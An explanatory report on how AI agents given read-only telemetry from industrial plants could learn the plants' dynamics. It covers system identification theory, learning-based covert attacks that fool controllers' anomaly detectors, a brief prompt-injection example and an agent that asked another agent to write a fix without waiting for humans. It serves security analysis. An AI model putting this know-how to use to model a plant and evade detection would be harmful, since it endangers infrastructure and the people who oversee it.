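# Read-only access as a hazard when AI agents can learn system dynamics from telemetry

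## What read-only access permits and why it is treated as safe

An AI agent with read-only access to a system can read the system's data but cannot change its data, settings or behaviour. Organisations often regard such access as the safe way to let an agent near important equipment, reasoning that an agent that cannot write cannot break anything. For example, a water company that wants early warning of faults at a pumping station might give an agent measurements of pump speeds, pressures, flows, motor temperatures and the level in the tank that the pumps fill. The agent looks for signs of wear and notifies the maintenance team when it finds some, but it cannot start or stop a pump.

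After a month, the agent will have seen about thirty daily cycles of demand. It may know at what level the pumps start, how fast the tank empties on a hot evening, how long the pressure takes to settle after a pump stops, and how far a reading can deviate from normal before somebody reacts. Nobody asked it to learn these things, but it needs to know some of them to recognise a fault. The same knowledge would interest a person who wanted to damage the station. Whether a month of data is enough to learn it, and how much it would help such a person, are empirical questions.

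Engineers call the pumps, pipes and water together the plant, meaning the physical process that a control system regulates. Sensors measure the plant, and actuators such as motors and valves act on it. A controller compares a measurement with a setpoint, the value it tries to maintain (such as four metres of water in the tank), and drives the actuators to close the gap. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. Telemetry is the measurements, logs and status data that a system reports about its own operation. A historian is the database that stores this process data over time. An agent that gains access to a historian can immediately read data from the past year instead of waiting for new data to accumulate.

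### Least privilege and the read-only default

The default rests on the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Nothing in the paper suggests that a program satisfies the principle just by being read-only. The paper sorts security violations into three kinds and lists the unauthorised release of information first, before unauthorised modification and denial of use. Unauthorised release includes the case of an intruder who sees only patterns in how others use information and infers some of the content from them.

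In one of their examples, an airline lets a reservation clerk make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but may not want the clerk to print the whole passenger list. The clerk can then change the list without being able to read all of it. In another, a warehouse system reports the state of the stock. These reports are effectively telemetry, and the company may restrict them even among its own staff, because readers might be able to infer from them how well the warehouse manager is doing the job.

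Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished permission to read from permission to write, and defined confinement as letting a borrowed program have data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Read-only permission does not provide confinement. It is also not automatically the least privilege, since a job that needs one pump's vibration readings does not need access to the whole historian.

Recent guidance for AI agents keeps the principle of least privilege but focuses on actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls strict adherence to least privilege critical. It tells organisations to deploy agents in phases, expanding access and autonomy as experience accumulates, and to divide duties among separate roles, including "Reader" and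 "Actuator". One of its examples of an over-broad permission does concern reading. In that example, a calendar bot can see all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's. But the longer scenarios mostly end with an agent changing something, such as approving payments or deleting firewall logs. An organisation that takes its priorities from those scenarios will naturally give an agent read access first and reserve its caution for write access.

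Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the task seems to involve only reading.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in six other countries, shows this default even more plainly for industrial sites. Its example of how operators should monitor an AI system is a predictive-maintenance system with read-only access to OT data, nearly identical to the pumping-station agent. It also works through a fictional business case for using past sensor readings and maintenance records to predict the failure of an industrial generator thirty days ahead. The only risk it lists for that project is that a poor prediction could lead the company to replace equipment too early, though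 it does require the company to protect the aggregated data in transit and at rest, and to log access to it.

Elsewhere in the same guidance, CISA and its partners warn that centralising operational data creates a risk of its own, because attackers can use the data to achieve "a more targeted engineering impact". They add that measurements of voltage, temperature, pressure and flow can give insight into how a system behaves. The agencies therefore recognise the hazard, but they omit it from the risk line of their worked example. They also favour designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI system, so that the system has no standing connection inward. This closes a path into the plant but does not limit what the recipient can learn from the data.

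### An adversary with three resources

Control engineers can state more exactly what reading can and cannot do. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes an adversary by three properties. Prior knowledge is what the adversary already knows about the plant, the controller and the anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when measurements depart from a model's predictions. Disclosure resources are the sensor and actuator signals the adversary can read. Disruption resources are the means to alter or block those signals, or to act on the process directly.

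In slightly simplified form, their equation for a plant and controller under attack is

η(k+1) = A η(k) + B a(k) + noise.

Here η(k) is the combined state of plant and controller at time step k, and the matrix A describes how that state develops when nobody interferes. The term a(k) is the adversary's action, and the matrix B records which parts of the system that action can reach. The adversary chooses the action by some policy g, so that

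a(k) = g(K, I(k)),

where K is the prior knowledge and I(k) is the record of signals read up to that moment. The record I(k) appears only inside the choice of action. It has no term of its own in the equation for the state. If the adversary has no disruption resources, B is zero, the attack term vanishes, and the plant runs exactly as it would have run with nobody watching. An adversary may read every sensor for ten years without moving the water level by a millimetre.

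Teixeira and colleagues write that "disclosure resources alone cannot disrupt the system operation." This is the best argument for the read-only default, and it is correct within its terms. It does not depend on the agent having good intentions or limited intelligence, because an agent with no inputs to the plant (B equal to zero) cannot harm it at that moment, however capable the agent is.

In formally defining disclosure, the same paper notes that reading gathers intelligence which may enable more complex attacks. Its example is the replay attack, in which an adversary reuses recorded sensor data. In the paper's scheme, this attack requires no prior knowledge of the system, only the recording and the ability to corrupt signals. The covert attack is at the other extreme and requires full knowledge of the plant, controller and detector. The scheme treats that knowledge as something the adversary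 already has. An agent that learned the plant's behaviour from telemetry would be building at least part of that knowledge (K) from the data it reads (I), and could move toward attacks that require more knowledge without gaining any new permissions.

The safety argument therefore depends on B staying at zero, both for the agent and for anyone who obtains what the agent has learned. B may not always stay at zero. In Microsoft's account of the "Reader" role, the workflow expands after the first deployment to include fixing the issues the agent finds. The agent then needs write access, and the team grants broader access than it intended without rethinking the role. At the pumping station, this could happen if someone let the agent adjust the pumps because it had predicted faults so well.

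An agent with read-only access can also act through others. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an incident-response agent at the AI company Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer. The agent had read-only access to production logs, and could also post messages in the company's chat system and draft documents. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During a later incident, the agent found the cause of the fault in the logs and, since no human had yet arrived, asked a second agent with access to the code to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production, and no harm followed. Because the agent could send messages, it was not strictly read-only, but few useful agents are, since even an agent that only predicts faults must be able to report them. Clinton advises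 setting limits on access and actions rather than relying on what the current model seems unable to do.

Withdrawing write access ends an agent's ability to write, but withdrawing read access only stops the flow of new data and leaves the old data wherever it has already gone. CISA makes the related point that a pressure reading that would otherwise be of passing interest may persist, in statistical form, inside a model trained on it.

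### Three routes from reading to harm

Discussions of risky read access treat several mechanisms as one, though they call for different remedies. In the simplest, a reader obtains credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, that grant further access. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), first published by the security company XM Cyber on 15 January 2026, reports an example in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running AI systems. The service's nominally read-only "Viewer" role let a user take control of a machine in one type of computing cluster. The user could then obtain the credentials of an account that Google automatically attaches to the cluster, and use them to read and write data in storage and other services.

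The finding applied only to projects that ran such a cluster, and when Shparaga and Hasson tested the credentials, they could not use them to manage identities and permissions. Google replied that the service was "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team. The role's label was misleading because the role granted more than permission to read, and a provider could fix this by removing the extra permissions. The case is good evidence that administrators should check what a "Viewer" can really do, but it offers very little evidence about what anyone can learn from data.

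Prompt injection is a different mechanism, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The harm still depends on the agent being able to take some action. Defences can therefore target either the content, by filtering it or marking it as untrusted, or the agent's actions.

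The remaining mechanism, and the subject of this report, is learning how the system behaves. The pumping-station agent collects levels, flows and pump speeds until it can predict what the station will do next. This is an informal version of system identification, in which engineers estimate a mathematical model from recorded inputs and outputs. The agent reads no passwords and encounters no hostile text, and all its permissions work as labelled. No patch can prevent this learning, because the agent needs the same information that reveals the station's behaviour.

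Sensible tests designed for the other two risks can also miss this one. The first of Clinton's four questions for assessing an agent is what untrusted content it takes in, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. If the answer is nothing, Clinton puts the agent-specific risk near zero and recommends moving quickly. A company's own pump readings would ordinarily count as trusted, so the pumping-station agent would pass at once. Another question covers the scope and severity of the worst outcome. A reviewer could raise the risk there, but only if they already understood that a year of tank levels can reveal how the system behaves.

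None of this establishes that the hazard is large. The evidence must show how much reading adds to the harm an agent could do if it, or someone it informs, later gained a means to act. In the terms of Teixeira and colleagues, one should compare two adversaries with the same prior knowledge K and disruption resources B, only one of whom has the record I. The record makes no difference while B is zero, but once B is nonzero the difference may be anywhere from trivial to decisive.

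The hazard would be trivial if the telemetry of a well-run station varied too little to reveal much, or if an adversary could learn as much from documents. CISA describes network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety-related information as highly valuable to adversaries, and someone who already has those may gain little from a month of tank levels. The hazard would also be trivial if the crudest interference did as much damage as the best-informed, since a person who can switch off every pump does not need a model of the tank. Showing that the hazard is serious would therefore take evidence both that an agent can build an accurate model of a plant and that the model lets the same adversary do damage that is worse, more certain or harder to notice than it could do without the model.

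## What theory says can be learned by observation alone

Control engineers often build models of a plant from recorded data to design better controllers, and they know in some detail when the data suffice. Most of their theory of system identification also applies to an agent that only reads the data. But if the data are uninformative, an agent without write access can't run an experiment on the plant, as an engineer could, and has to wait for an event that makes the data informative.

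### Fitting a model to a log

The simplest useful model has one state and one input:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k).

Here x(k) is the state at time step k, such as a temperature, and u(k) is the input at that step, such as the output of a heater. The number a is the share of the present state that carries over to the next step, and b is the effect of one unit of input. In this model the system dynamics are just these two numbers. Without input, the state decays if a is between 0 and 1 and grows if a is greater than 1.

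Most plants need more than one number to describe their state. In matrix form the model becomes

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k),

where x is now a list of n quantities, u is a list of m inputs, and w stands for disturbances that nobody controls. The matrix A records how each quantity affects every other one a step later, and B records how each input affects each quantity. (This B describes the plant's ordinary inputs. In the adversary model of Teixeira and colleagues, the same letter described what an attacker could reach.) A plant with ten state variables and three inputs has 130 unknown numbers in A and B.

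The usual way to estimate them is least squares. One takes a candidate A and B, uses them to predict each reading from the one before, squares the prediction errors and adds them up. The estimate is the pair with the smallest total:

(Â, B̂) = the A and B that minimise Σ ‖x(k+1) − A x(k) − B u(k)‖².

This regression takes a log and a few lines of code. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) presents it as a classical forerunner of world models, the learned representations that AI agents use to predict their surroundings and plan. It is harder to determine whether the log contains enough information to recover the system's dynamics.

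### Excitation

Suppose x is the temperature of a room in degrees above outdoors, and u is the heater's output on some scale. All night the room stays at a steady 20 with the heater at 4. Every line of the log then gives the same equation,

20 = 20a + 4b.

Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy 20a + 4b = 20, including a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 (18 + 2 = 20), and a = 0.8 and b = 1.0 (16 + 4 = 20). The first pair describes a well-insulated room with a weak heater, and the second a draughty room with a strong one. Both rooms produce the same log, so a thousand more lines of it would not show which room it came from.

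Switching the heater off once makes it possible to find both a and b, which a whole night of data could not do. After the heater goes off, the next reading is 18. With u = 0, the model gives 18 = 20a, so a = 0.9, and substituting this into the earlier equation gives b = 0.5.

Engineers call this kind of variation in the inputs excitation. Even from the steady log, which lacked it, an observer could have learned that both rooms settle at 5 degrees for each unit of heater output, and so predicted that a heater at 6 would bring either room to 30 degrees. But the observer could not have predicted how fast the temperature would change. Five steps after a heater failure, the well-insulated room is still at 11.8 degrees and the draughty one is down to 6.6, a difference that matters if the pipes could freeze.

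In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) consider the simplest case, a single measurement y = φθ, where φ is known and θ is unknown. They prove that the data determine θ if and only if φ is not zero. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. Lean defines division by zero to give zero, so when φ = 0 the estimate y/φ is 0 whatever the true θ is, and someone who saw only that output could not tell that the data had left θ undetermined.

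*BLISS* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for the matrix model. If the log is a table with one row for each time step and one column for each state variable and each input, then without noise one can recover A and B uniquely if and only if no column is a weighted sum of the others. The condition fails in the steady room because the heater column is always one fifth of the temperature column, but the switch-off breaks that proportion.

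A log that fails this test may still determine part of the model. In *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) define the visible subspace as the part of a system's state space that its starting state and inputs can reach. They prove that if the record is varied enough within this subspace, all models that fit the record must agree there, though they can differ arbitrarily outside it. They also tested four estimation methods on 270 simulated cases with ten state variables. Without noise, three of the methods recovered the visible part almost exactly, but their error for the whole system stayed well above zero. The fourth, a neural method trained by gradient descent, did worse on both measures.

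Ulusarslan and colleagues also warn that an estimation method will return one of the many systems that fit the data, often with no sign that others exist, and that this system may predict wrongly under new conditions. An adversary could therefore be confident in a wrong model. This only partly protects the plant, since someone who acts on a wrong model may still do damage.

Ordinary operation excites some plants more than others, and evidence from buildings suggests that it often provides too little excitation to learn from. *Self-Excitation* (2015) simulated a two-zone building under thermostat control and found that an algorithm with no prior estimates needed deliberate extra variation to learn the building's thermal behaviour. It predicts the same for most real buildings. *Building Model Identification during Regular Operation* (2016) fitted a model to data from two weekends of excitation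 experiments, then checked it against a weekend in autumn. It adds that prior knowledge of a building can make up for limited excitation. *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) gives a theoretical reason: if there are only a few candidate models, one need only excite the parts of the system on which they disagree. Someone who already has the engineering drawings can therefore learn from much less varied telemetry.

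A read-only agent cannot run such experiments, but start-ups, shutdowns, power cuts and maintenance tests serve as unintended ones. They all excite the plant, and a data historian records them. For learning dynamics, whether a log covers a few of these events therefore matters more than how long it is.

### When a controller hides the plant

In the heating example, somebody turned the heater off for reasons unrelated to the temperature, whereas an automatic controller computes the input from the state.

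Let x now be how far the temperature of a chemical reactor is from its setpoint, and u the correction that the controller applies, with u = −0.4x. Substituting this into the model gives

x(k+1) = (a − 0.4b)·x(k).

Suppose the log shows each deviation shrinking to 70 per cent of its size at every step. Then a − 0.4b = 0.7, and the log gives no other information about a and b. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the reactor drifts back to its setpoint by itself when the controller stops. If a = 1.1 and b = 1.0, which fit the log just as well, any deviation grows by a tenth at each step once the controller stops. An observer therefore cannot tell from this log whether the controller is preventing a runaway. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same holds in the matrix model whenever the input is a fixed multiple of the state, u = Kx. Only the combination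 A + BK can then be recovered, however much data one collects.

Feedback makes a plant's dynamics harder to learn from observation even when it doesn't hide them completely. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) points out that feedback makes a plant's inputs correlate with the disturbances acting on it. For example, when someone opens a window, the room cools and the heater works harder, so an analyst who fits a model carelessly may conclude that heating has very little effect.

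This result offers the operator of a well-controlled plant only limited reassurance, because it requires the controller's multiple to stay fixed, and in real plants it does not always do so. If an engineer retunes the reactor's controller to u = −0.2x, deviations shrink to 80 per cent of their size in the self-correcting reactor and to 90 per cent in the unstable one, so the two logs differ. Changes of setpoint can have a similar effect. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a simple example in which an observer can separate the process from the controller in closed-loop data only if the observer knows the controller's gain and either the setpoint or a disturbance varies. *Closed-Loop Identification of Periodically Time-Varying Systems via Cyclic Reformulation* (2026) recovers a model of a plant whose dynamics change in a regular cycle,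 even one that would be unstable without its controller. Its method requires the setpoint signal, the controller's equations, the length of the cycle and the number of state variables.

Knowing the input's effect also removes the ambiguity. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) shows that when the matrix B is known, a sufficiently varied record of the states determines A, even if the inputs depend linearly on those states. In the reactor example, a reader who learned from a data sheet that b = 0.5 could immediately work out that a = 0.9. The protection that feedback gives therefore depends partly on whether the reader has documents such as controller settings and equipment specifications, which can resolve the ambiguity in a log. An operator who assesses a telemetry feed by itself may underestimate how much it reveals.

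A designer could try to preserve the ambiguity. *Unidentifiability of System Dynamics* (2023) proves that an observer cannot identify a linear system's dynamics if the controller confines its inputs to fewer dimensions than are available. But this restriction also gives the controller fewer ways to act on the system.

### Noise, hidden states and conditions never seen

The examples so far assumed perfect readings and no disturbances. Disturbances make an estimate less precise, but they also excite the plant. Tsiamis and colleagues take the model x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w(k), with no input and independent random disturbances w. They cite a classical result that, for large T, the error of the least-squares estimate of a after T readings is roughly normal with variance (1 − a²)/T. If a = 0.9, the typical error is about 0.044 after 100 readings. It takes a hundred times as many readings, about a week's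 worth at one a minute, to reduce that error tenfold to 0.0044. For the reactor whose input is always −0.4x, however, more data improves only the estimate of a − 0.4b and never determines a and b separately.

Many plants also have states that nobody measures. The walls of a room store heat, so the same air temperature can be followed by quite different drops, depending on how long the heating has been on. Methods exist for estimating models with hidden states from inputs and outputs, as Zhu explains, but the result is generally not unique because different sets of internal quantities can produce the same visible behaviour. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the readings.

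Leaving the inputs out of the log matters more. Zhu distinguishes passive data (observations alone) from data that also record the actions taken. A model trained on passive data predicts the next observation from earlier ones, but it needs recorded actions to learn directly how the system responds to them. The agent in the heating example could learn from temperatures alone that the room is usually warm by eight in the morning, but not what one more unit of heater output does. A reader can therefore learn less about control from measurements alone than from measurements and commands together, although a reader may sometimes guess the commands from their effects.

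The dynamics can also change. Pumps wear, filters clog, and opening a window changes a room's value of *a*. A single model fitted to a whole year of data may therefore describe an average that doesn't match the plant's behavior on any day.

The most important limit is that observation may not reveal how a plant behaves in conditions it has never visited. A linear model fitted between 15 and 25 degrees will still give a prediction for 90, but at 90 a valve may stick or a reaction may speed up. Harm often occurs in such conditions, and operators take care to avoid them, so a well-run plant's log tends to have the least data on the conditions an adversary would most want to understand. However, a log containing alarm thresholds reveals roughly where operators believe the danger begins, even if the plant has never been near it.

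Flexible, general-purpose learning methods are also subject to this limit. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can settle into different patterns of long-run behaviour depending on where they start. It proves that black-box deep learning, given data from only some of these patterns and no suitable assumptions about the system's structure, will generally fail to learn a model that holds for the rest.

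Later work has weakened that barrier. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, trained models on families of related systems recorded at different values of a control parameter, such as a rate or a forcing. The models accurately predicted how a system would behave past a tipping point, where its long-run behaviour changes in kind, without any data from beyond that point. To do this, they built in two common features of physical systems: a control parameter usually affects only a few mechanisms, and the place where a system settles can shift independently of how it moves around that place. They also derived a bound on how far one can trust some of the predictions.

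So it is no longer safe to assume that a reader can learn nothing about a regime missing from the log. But the method of Trede and colleagues needs records from several settings of the relevant parameter, which a plant that always runs at one setting does not provide. An agent with access to twenty similar plants, each run a little differently, would be much better placed to use it.

### Learning a plant and then deceiving its controller

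Unlike these results, *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) analyzes how much a period of observation helps an adversary who can later interfere. The adversary only watches for the first L time steps. It then overrides both the readings that reach the controller and the commands that reach the plant, and it succeeds if the controller's anomaly detector misses the attack.

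The main results concern a plant with a single state,

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

The adversary knows that the plant has this form and how large the random disturbances w typically are, and it sees every state and command exactly. It lacks only the value of a. The controller has the true value of a and checks whether the variance of its prediction errors stays within a tolerance δ of the expected value. A better estimate of a makes the adversary's false readings more plausible. In the long run, they pass this check if the estimate is within √(δβ) of the true value, where 1/β is the average squared size of the false readings.

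Khojasteh and colleagues bound the adversary's chance of success from both sides. The lower bound says that an adversary who uses ordinary least squares will succeed with a probability of at least

1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2).

With δ = 0.1 and β = 1.1, values from one of the paper's examples, this guarantees nothing for the first thirteen steps. It guarantees about 30 per cent after 20 steps, 75 per cent after 40 and 97 per cent after 80. Better learning methods might exceed these figures, so a defender should treat them as lower bounds.

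The upper bound holds for every possible learning method. It assumes that a could lie anywhere between −R and R with equal probability, and it caps the chance of success at

(I + 1) / log₂(R/√(δβ)),

where I is the mutual information between a and the adversary's record, meaning the number of bits that the record reveals about a. The denominator measures how finely the adversary must pin a down. The cap is loose when there is little to learn. With R = 0.9 and the same δ and β, an adversary who had seen nothing at all could guess a = 0 and be close enough about 37 per cent of the time, but the formula permits 69 per cent. It says more when the initial uncertainty is wide and the record carries little information.

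In simulations, an adversary who had learned a model from 8 steps deceived the controller more often than one who replayed 20 steps of recorded sensor data. Both had the same power to alter signals, so the comparison helps show what a model adds to a raw recording. It did not include an adversary who had read nothing, and it measured how often the adversary stayed hidden, not how much damage followed.

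The model assumes the adversary knows that a unit of command moves the state by exactly one unit. This assumption helps the adversary because knowing the input effect, b, removes the ambiguity that feedback created in the reactor example. For plants with several states, Khojasteh and colleagues note that some control actions may not reveal all the dynamics, so they also assume sufficient excitation. They leave to future work plants with an unknown input effect or partly hidden states, and adversaries who see only some of the signals.

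A controller can add a random signal to its commands to make learning harder. In one set of their simulations, this reduced the adversary's success for a given period of observation. But they warn that strong noise can speed up some learning methods, because the added signal also excites the plant.

Everything after the watching phase requires disruption resources. The theorems show that a short period of reading can greatly help an adversary who later acquires those resources, provided that the plant is simple and the adversary already knows nearly everything else about it.

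### Why access control does not govern inference

In computer security, access control determines which data a user may obtain, but not what the user can infer from them. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described a much stricter property called noninterference. Each of a system's inputs and outputs is either "high", meaning secret, or "low", meaning visible to anybody. The system has the property if changing only the high inputs never changes the low outputs. Even a very clever observer who sees only the low inputs and outputs then learns nothing about the high inputs.

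The heating example fits this definition if we treat a and b as the secret input and the log as the visible output. During the steady night, replacing the well-insulated room with the draughty one leaves the log unchanged, so an observer cannot tell from the log which room it is. When the heater goes off, one room drops to 18 and the other to 16, and noninterference fails. Identifiability and noninterference both concern whether two different secrets would produce the same visible record, which the engineer hopes to avoid and the security designer hopes to achieve.

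Noninterference is so strict that few useful systems can satisfy it. A password check, for example, has to reveal whether a guess was right. A useful maintenance feed could not satisfy it for the whole plant either, because the feed has to reveal wear, and wear in a pump is a change in the pump's dynamics. Theorists therefore often measure how many bits a system leaks instead of requiring that it leak nothing. The mutual information in the upper bound of Khojasteh and colleagues is one such measure.

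Access control is particularly weak against what security specialists call the aggregation problem, in which individually harmless records reveal something sensitive when combined. For example, a company database might have three tables that all staff may read. The travel table shows that the finance director and two other employees will be in Leeds on 4 May. The staff table shows that those two employees are the company's merger lawyers. The suppliers table shows that a struggling supplier has its head office in Leeds. No single table contains a secret, but someone who reads all three may well guess that the company is planning a takeover. Making any one table confidential would hinder ordinary work, and might not help if the same facts were available elsewhere.

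In the heating log, the steady reading gives one equation in two unknowns. The reading after the switch-off gives a but not b. Together, the two readings determine both a and b. Ulusarslan and colleagues describe the general case, in which each record could have come from any of a set of systems, and a reader with several records need only consider the systems common to all the sets. A new record narrows the possibilities if it shows the plant doing something that the earlier ones did not.

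An access system that judges each request separately would approve both heating records, since neither is sensitive alone. It would also approve a year of tank levels one reading at a time. Some methods, such as differential privacy, track how much repeated answers reveal in total. But even an exact total for one feed leaves out the data sheets, controller settings and logs of similar plants that a reader may have obtained elsewhere.

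## Laboratory studies of learning an industrial process from its data

Security researchers have tried to learn how motors, water tanks, a nuclear reactor and a battery store behave from the data they produce in ordinary use. The researchers usually assume that the data is being read by an intruder on the plant's network. An authorised AI agent would see similar numbers but have an easier task, because it receives labelled data and may go on reading for years, whereas an intruder has to avoid notice and often has to work out what each number means.

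### A motor observed as it starts

De Sá, Carmo and Machado (2016), in *Covert Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, simulated an electric motor whose speed a controller regulates over a network. An observer records the commands going to the motor and the speed readings coming back. At each step k, the speed y depends on the two previous speeds and the two previous commands u:

y(k) = −g₃ y(k−1) − g₄ y(k−2) + g₁ u(k−1) + g₂ u(k−2).

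Two more numbers, c₁ and c₂, describe the controller. De Sá and colleagues assumed that the observer knows the types of motor and controller, and therefore knows the form of both equations but not the six values. They compare this to breaking a code when the encryption method is public and the attacker has both the original messages and their encrypted versions, but not the key.

Each time the motor started, the observer recorded two seconds of data at 50 samples a second, or about 100 readings of each signal. At start-up, the setpoint jumps from zero to its running value, which provides excitation that is missing when the motor runs at constant speed. The controller also responds to accumulated past errors, so its commands are not a fixed multiple of the current speed. If they were, feedback could prevent the observer from distinguishing the motor's behavior from the controller's.

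De Sá and colleagues fitted the model 100 times for each of four rates at which the observer missed samples. The table gives the results for the lowest and highest rates.

| Coefficient | True value | Mean estimate, no samples missed | Mean estimate, 20% missed | Standard deviation, 20% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.270 | 0.141 |
| g₂ | 0.279 | 0.297 | 0.334 | 0.224 |
| g₃ | −1.546 | −1.541 | −1.531 | 0.086 |
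| g₄ | 0.565 | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.083 |
| c₁ | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.006 |
| c₂ | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.167 | 0.006 |

The observer learned the controller almost perfectly, even with 20 per cent of the samples missing, but the motor was harder to learn. With that many missing, the average estimates of g₁ and g₂ were each wrong by about a fifth, in opposite directions, so their sum was wrong by only about 2 per cent. The observer could therefore estimate quite well how much a command changes the speed in total, but not how that effect divides between one step and the next. Individual estimates also varied widely, and the standard deviation of the g₂ estimates was nearly as large as g₂ itself.

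De Sá and colleagues also tested the models by using them to design an interference with the commands that should make the motor overshoot its target speed by 50 per cent. They then applied it to the simulated motor. The overshoot was 49 per cent when the model came from complete data and 46 per cent when a fifth of the samples were missing.

This result is more relevant than most because it connects the quality of a model to the control it gives over a physical effect. But the test used coefficients averaged over the 100 runs, which favors the adversary more than a single start-up would. The simulation also left out network delay and measurement noise. The informed adversary was accurate, but the simulation did not include an adversary without a model, so we don't know how much worse one would have done.

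### Reactors, batteries and the limits of waiting

Later experiments moved to more complicated plants. De Sá, Prado and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures*, review them as passive system identification, in which the observer learns a model only from signals already flowing through the system and injects none. In 2018, researchers learned a linearised model that approximates a large heavy-water reactor near its usual operating point. A 2019 study dealt with noisy data.

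Both used the same approach as the motor study, which requires the observer to know how many past inputs and outputs the equation contains. The review notes that an observer may be able to infer this from the type of plant and controller, and that the approach has trouble with non-linear plants, in which doubling an input need not double its effect.

Experiments on battery storage in 2021 and 2022 relaxed these requirements. Researchers trained neural networks on the traffic between a controller and a real battery store coupled to a solar power plant. The observer did not know the algorithms in the store's several layers of control, but the networks reproduced its behaviour well enough for the researchers to use them as stand-ins for the battery. According to the review, such a network is harder to interpret than an equation. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the battery,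 but someone looking for its weak point would have to probe the network.

The review lists three main limits of passive learning: it is slow because the observer must wait for informative events, it can fail while a plant holds steady, and the model becomes inaccurate if the plant changes. A motor that starts every morning gives the observer two seconds of useful data a day, and one that runs continuously may give none for months. If an engineer retunes the controller, the estimates of c₁ and c₂ are wrong and the observer has to start again.

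These limits restrict an intruder more than an authorised agent. Every extra week on a network gives the defenders another chance to find the intruder, whereas the agent is supposed to be there. The agent can also find past start-ups in a historian and refit its model if the plant changes. Of the three limits, only the steady plant restricts both about equally.

### A water plant's rules from controller memory

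The motor studies began with equations and looked for missing numbers. In *Towards Reverse Engineering of Industrial Physical Processes* (2022), Ceccato, Driouich and colleagues wanted to find out what an outsider could learn about a plant from only the values in its controllers' memory, without knowing what any of them stood for.

Their plant was a simplified version of Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a research facility that is itself a scaled-down water-treatment works. It had three tanks, holding 80, 20 and 1 gallons, each with its own controller. Water passed from the first tank through a filter to the second, and then through a purifying unit. Clean water left the plant, and the rest collected in the third tank until a pump returned it to the filter.

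Ceccato and colleagues logged the memory of all three controllers once a second for six hours of normal operation, which covered roughly twelve of the plant's cycles of about half an hour each. They also captured messages between the controllers. They then separated constant values from changing ones, looked for changes that regularly followed others, and searched for relations that held throughout the log.

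The analysis identified which numbers were water levels, which were commands to pumps and valves, and which were setpoints. The first tank's level, for instance, moved between 40 and 80, and two constants in its controller's memory had exactly those values. For the third tank, the plotted levels alone suggested an upper limit of 9, but the stored constant showed that it was 10.

The analysis also recovered the rules connecting levels to commands. One command switched on when the first tank fell to 40, the level began to rise, and the command switched off at 80. The second tank took about 13 seconds to fill and about 33 seconds to drain, while the third took about 27 minutes to fill and about half a minute to drain. One value in the second controller always matched two values in the first, which showed that the second controller was sending requests to the first.

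However, Ceccato and colleagues could not establish where water enters and leaves the system, whether pipes connect the tanks, or which devices control inflow and which control outflow. They knew that the first tank's level rises exactly when a certain command is on, but not that the command runs a pump that fills the tank. The log also showed the first tank's level falling while the second's rose. This could mean that water was flowing from one to the other, or that the tanks were unconnected and their valves were controlled by the same command. The example of the well-insulated and draughty rooms has the same ambiguity.

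The researchers judged their results by comparing them with a design they already knew, and gave no numerical score. They left for future work how many of the relations known to the plant's engineers such an analysis can find. Their search method could detect only linear relations among at most three variables, so it would miss many of the interactions in a larger plant.

Ceccato and colleagues also warn that readings taken too far apart can miss important events, such as the highest level before a tank starts to drain. Their second tank filled and emptied in less than a minute. A data historian that kept one value a minute would have recorded that cycle poorly but the third tank's slow rise quite well.

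Reading a controller's memory changes nothing in the plant, but it does create network traffic. Each reading requires a request and a reply from the controller, and in this study the requests recurred every second for six hours. A defender who knows which machines normally query a controller can therefore notice an unfamiliar one. This does little to catch an agent that reads from a historian, which has already collected the data. The agent sends no requests to the controllers, and its queries to the historian look like part of its assigned work.

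### Why labels and diagrams matter

A plant's own documents usually state the facts missing from the water study. In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017), Green, Krotofil and Abbasi coined the term "process comprehension" for knowing which components and characteristics keep an industrial process running safely. They argued that getting into a controller may be easy, but producing a chosen physical effect unnoticed requires a great deal of knowledge about the process. They wanted to correct the impression that industrial sites are easy targets for anybody.

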